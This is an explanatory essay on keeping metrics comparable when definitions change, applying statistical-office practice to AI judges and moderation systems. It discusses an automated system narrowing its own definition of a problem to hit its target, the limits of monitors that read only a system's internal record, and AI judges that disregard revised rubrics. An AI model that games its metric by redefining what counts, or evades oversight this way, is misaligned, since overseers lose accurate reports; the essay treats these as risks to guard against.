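Banning changes to a definition would keep the trend readable, but it would also preserve known errors. For more than eighty years, the FBI used a definition of rape that excluded male victims. A changing definition can be a sign of learning. A moderation team that discovers how abusers disguise their threats, for example, has good reason to widen its definition of a threat.

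Switching to a better definition can make a metric rise even while the thing it measures falls. Suppose 1,000 posts a month contain threats, and the old definition counts 400 of them while a better one would count 800. During the switch, the true number falls to 900. The metric rises 80%, from 400 to 720, although threats have fallen by 10%. The jump shows that threats were always more common than the old count implied, which may justify a larger moderation budget, but it doesn't show that threats are spreading or that earlier moderation failed.

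Freezing the old definition can also give the wrong trend. Suppose open threats fall from 400 to 200 a month while coded ones rise from 100 to 500. Counting only open threats shows a 50% fall, but counting both kinds shows a 40% rise. The team needs the trend from the wider definition, which is valid as long as the team applies that definition to both months.

Statistical offices, too, often keep surveys unchanged for as long as possible to avoid interrupting a series, according to Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton. But their rules allow for better definitions. Eurostat's *Data revision policy* treats a new definition or classification as a "major revision", separate from routine updates and error corrections, and says the aim is to match the statistics to what they measure. Guidelines from CMFB (2007), an EU committee of statisticians and central bankers, acknowledge that major revisions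 may change how people assess the economy or society.

A better measure may also need time before it can show a trend. ONS (2025) introduced new survey questions to measure domestic abuse better, but according to BBC News' *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says*, it warned against comparing years because the estimates were still in development.

### Giving the rule a version number

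Version numbers show readers which definition was used for a figure. CESSDA's *Versioning*, a policy from a consortium of European social science archives, gives each list of categories a three-part number, such as 1.2.3, whose parts mark major, minor and smaller changes. A version number alone doesn't show what changed, but a table can. The UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note on the ISIC, Rev. 4* (2024) accompanied a table that links the old and new classes in the UN's revised classification of industries and gives the type of change for each entry.

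An AI judge's version has to cover everything that affects the score, including the model, prompt, rubric and scale. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends separate versions for the scoring procedure, the set of categories and the system under test. A change to any of these can make old and new scores incomparable, but each needs a different repair. An operator can reclassify old cases if the categories changed, while the old scores may still be correct if the tested system changed.

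CESSDA decides how large a change is by assessing its logic. Doing the same for a judge's prompt would be risky, because rewording the prompt can change many verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. A safer policy would be to rescore a fixed set of cases after every edit and classify the edit as major or minor by its measured effect.

### Running the old and new rules side by side

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Methods changes and official statistics* recommends that producers pilot a new method and run it in parallel with the old one, ideally so that they can compare the two directly, and that they publish the results. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) describes how to do this in stages. Statisticians start with a small trial of the new method alongside the normal survey. If it reveals no major change,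 they extend the trial. Finally, they move nearly everyone to the new method but keep a small group on the old one.

Cost is the main obstacle to a parallel run. According to *Measuring discontinuities* (2017), a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, most budgets don't allow one large enough to measure the break with the intended precision. Statisticians then have to use time-series models, which are less reliable.

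Survey statisticians usually give the old and new questionnaires to different people, so chance differences between the two groups blur the comparison. An AI system can avoid this problem with dual coding, which means scoring the same cases under both rules. Suppose the old rule counts 5% of cases and the new one 6%. With separate samples, an operator would need about 8,200 cases in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With dual coding, if the new rule adds 1.5% of cases and drops 0.5%, about 1,600 cases are enough, which takes 3,200 verdicts instead of 16,400.

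The comparison is possible only while the old judge still exists. An operator who learns that a host will retire the judge model should run the comparison before the retirement date.

### Revising the past and marking the break

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) tells producers to give advance notice of planned changes in method, explain their nature and extent, and provide "a consistent back series where possible". A back series shows what past figures would have been under the new definition. For an AI system, the operator can produce one by running the new judge on the old cases, even if the old judge is no longer available. If rescoring every case costs too much, the operator can rescore a random sample from each past period. An operator who must delete posts for privacy reasons could keep a small sample with permission.

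The New Zealand Government's *Managing data changes for comparison over time* also calls for an analysis of how the old and revised series differ, and an explanation of how the revision affects earlier published commentary. For an automated system, the equivalent of commentary is its past decisions. If the revised series shows that harm was falling when the system tightened its rules, someone should reconsider the tighter rules as well as correct the chart.

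Where no back series is possible, the break needs a visible mark. SDMX's *CL OBS STATUS* (2025), a list of codes that statistical organisations use to exchange data, uses code B for a figure whose content or method differs from the previous period's. Only the first figure after the break gets the flag, so a program that compares March with June has to check April, May and June. The Greek statistical authority, ELSTAT, also asks for the period of each break, the reason for it and how the statisticians treated it.

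### Which rule should drive the response in the meantime

Statistical codes have no rule for when to suspend an automatic response, because statistical offices publish figures and leave action to others. The nearest rule is to warn users before a change. Digital Health and Care Wales' *Revisions, errors and postponements* commits to announcing substantial changes in method, and their likely effect, before the revised figures are published, so that users have time to absorb the changes.

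Software can't respond to a warning in that way, so its operator has to build in the pause. The simplest arrangement is to let the old rule keep driving the automatic response during the overlap, while people study the new figures. If the old judge is no longer available, the operator can hold the response at its last level. Under either arrangement, the response to a harm that only the new definition detects has to wait unless a person steps in. A large service might collect 1,600 cases within hours, but a small one could take months and would need a deadline for the decision.

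A figure can circulate before anyone has measured how a change in the survey questions affected it, as happened with the survey of anti-social behaviour in England and Wales. The questionnaire changed in April 2025, but ONS didn't publish its analysis of the change until August 2026. In the meantime, a Home Office minister quoted the survey's estimate of 38% for the year to September 2025, though about half of that year fell after the change (Parallel Parliament, *Anti-social Behaviour*, 2026). The quotation did little harm because the minister was answering a question about underreporting and didn't claim that the figure had risen. But a system that adjusted its response every week would have acted on the altered figures dozens of times before the analysis came out. ONS now plans to monitor more estimates by quarter of interview to catch such effects sooner.

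In April 2027, ONS plans to update the survey's priority order for types of crime to match the police's current rules. It intends to publish an analysis of the effect before making the change, which is a better sequence, and it expects no statistically significant impact on past estimates.

### Who may change the definition

Under the UK code, statisticians choose methods by impartial professional judgement, and the chief statistician or head of profession must approve major revisions. The Office for Statistics Regulation says statisticians should make the final decision about a change in method, partly to avoid suspicion of political or commercial pressure. EU rules have a similar aim, and Statistics Poland's *Ensuring Trust and Quality* describes professional independence as a core strength of the European code.

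The case for separation is stronger in an automated system, because a component that can both act and edit the definition can reach its target either by reducing the problem or by narrowing what counts as the problem. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a system that tries new judge prompts and keeps those that improve its metric will tend to select lenient ones. Separation prevents this by letting the acting component read the metric and propose a new definition, while somebody else decides whether to adopt it.

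Even when an independent body publishes a metric, the people responsible for the result may still control its definition. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes police-recorded crime, but the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, issued the clarification that reclassified many violent shop thefts as robbery. By contrast, for the target on violence against women and girls, ONS designs the survey questions and the government tries to bring the figure down.

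Separating real change from definitional change takes time and labour. ONS says its work on the priority order has taken longer than it expected. The second judge and the human labels also cost money. Moderators are often the first to see a new kind of abuse, while the people who define success may not work closely with the cases, so moderators need a quick way to propose changes. The Office for Statistics Regulation tells producers to keep the effort in proportion to the scale of the change, so an operator could skip the full procedure for an edit that barely changes results on the fixed cases.

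Even people who define a metric independently can be biased by what they have seen. Shankar and colleagues found that people often can't fully specify their criteria until they have read some outputs. But if they also know which wording would make the system look better, they may choose it without meaning to.

Reynolds follows a strict rule that nobody who has seen the outputs of a test should revise its expected response. One test item gave two conflicting instructions about which colour to name and told the model to follow "the previous instruction". The expected response was to point out the ambiguity, but two models answered "BLUE" and one answered "GREEN". Reynolds now suspects that other responses may also be defensible, but has left the expected response unchanged because revising it now would fit the standard to the results. Evaluators who haven't seen the outputs will review it instead.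 A milder rule might let the people who write the definitions read old cases, but not see how each proposed wording would affect the metric.

### What a system's own record cannot settle

An operator might hope to save labour by having the system check itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that this can't always work. Their argument, posted in October 2026, concerns a system's internal record, meaning every input, state, output and log that the system can read. To certify the system, a monitor must correctly decide whether it has drifted from its goal in every run that the deployment allows. The argument makes two assumptions:

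- Two possible runs leave exactly the same record, but the system has drifted in only one of them.
- The monitor's verdict depends only on the record and on fixed settings.

The monitor then has the same input in both runs, so it must produce the same result, which is wrong for one of the runs. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all use the same record.

Li and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to update service A but can reach it only through an alias, a name that points to a service. In one run the alias points to A, and in a second run it points to B. The agent's program, its inputs and every response it receives are identical in both runs, so nothing in its record shows that it updated the wrong service in the second run. Authenticated information about the service's identity would show which service it had updated.

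The same construction fits a success metric. Suppose a system keeps only its counts, which rise from 50 to 60. The problem may have grown by 20% under a fixed rule, or it may have shrunk by 20% while the rule became broader. Li and colleagues show that extra information is enough exactly when no two possible runs with different correct verdicts still look the same. Different uncertainties therefore call for different observations:

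| Two runs that look the same | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| The agent updated service A, or service B | An authenticated identity for the service |
| More cases occurred, or the rule became broader | Scores for the same old cases before and after |
| Answers became more correct, or only more convincing | Reliable outside labels for current answers |

The proof is so short that how much it matters in practice depends on its first assumption, which Li and colleagues say somebody has to establish for each deployment. That assumption often fails for definitional drift. A system that has kept its old cases and verdicts can score the cases again, which adds the new verdicts to its record. The two runs then no longer look the same, unless a host returns stored answers instead of running the judge. A system that has kept only counts can't score its old cases again.

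The argument also sets a high standard, because certification allows no errors. A monitor that reads only the record and catches most drift can still be useful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They also conclude, more broadly, that human judgement is indispensable. The proof shows only that a system sometimes needs outside information, which a sensor or a database could supply. The human role comes from their separate premise that the system serves human purposes, so only people or institutions may authorise its goal. An authorised revision then sets a new standard for judging later drift. That premise is reasonable, but it is a claim about authority, not a result about monitoring. Human approval also isn't reliable by itself. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the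 two alone.

### Counting the cases that change category

Reynolds (July 2026) proposes measuring *taxonomy drift*, the share of fixed cases whose category changes when somebody revises the codebook, the document that defines the categories. Each case is a prompt and a stored response, so changes in how the model responds do not affect the measure. It applies only to revisions presented as preserving the construct, the concept being measured.

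If 12 of 200 stored responses change category, taxonomy drift is 6%. This figure can show movement that a comparability ratio misses, as with the kidney cancer deaths that changed category even though the ratio was 1. It also includes noise. If the judge changes 5% of its labels when it reapplies the old codebook, that would account for most of the 6%, so the operator needs to measure that baseline too.

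Small revisions can add up even if each looks harmless. Li and colleagues use a formula for chains of steps that also applies here. If each revision preserves the construct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones did, then all n revisions preserve it with probability at least pⁿ. If p is 95%, this lower bound falls to about 51% after 13 revisions. An operator should therefore compare each new codebook with the original as well as with the previous version.

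When an operator deliberately changes a definition, some labels should change, so low drift can mean that the judge isn't applying the new definition. Reynolds cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues in which judges received modified definitions of safety. Applying them faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. Presenting the same rubric as a neutral classification task more than doubled their response to the modifications, which suggests that they could interpret the definitions but tended to keep using the concept of safety learned in training.

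A judge may also never use one of the categories. In Reynolds's pilot of 54 responses, when one judge could see the expected behaviour, it did better on task success than always guessing the most common label, but it never used the label "partial", which Reynolds had given to 11 responses. If an operator added a "partial" category to the codebook, such a judge might show almost no drift because it was not applying the new category. To detect this, people would have to label some cases under the new definition, especially cases that the two definitions treat differently.

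### Which steps researchers have tried on AI systems

Parallel running is supported by the best evidence, which comes from Zhang and Yang's comparisons of old and new judges. Chen, Zaharia and Zou in effect produced a back series when they rescored GPT-4's code from both months.

Version numbers are already in use. Li and colleagues, for example, take their figures for a Claude model from "time-horizon-1.0", a set of 169 tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. They specify which copy of the data they used because METR corrected it in March 2026. Readers can therefore trace the figures, but nobody appears to have tested whether version numbers or break flags stop an automated system from misreading a trend.

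Pausing the response and separating definition from action are borrowed practices. Han and Qu documented the harm that automatic responses can do but didn't test a pause. Zhou kept an accuracy check out of training but didn't compare rules about who may edit a definition. Taxonomy drift is also untested, because Reynolds's pilot didn't include a codebook revision.
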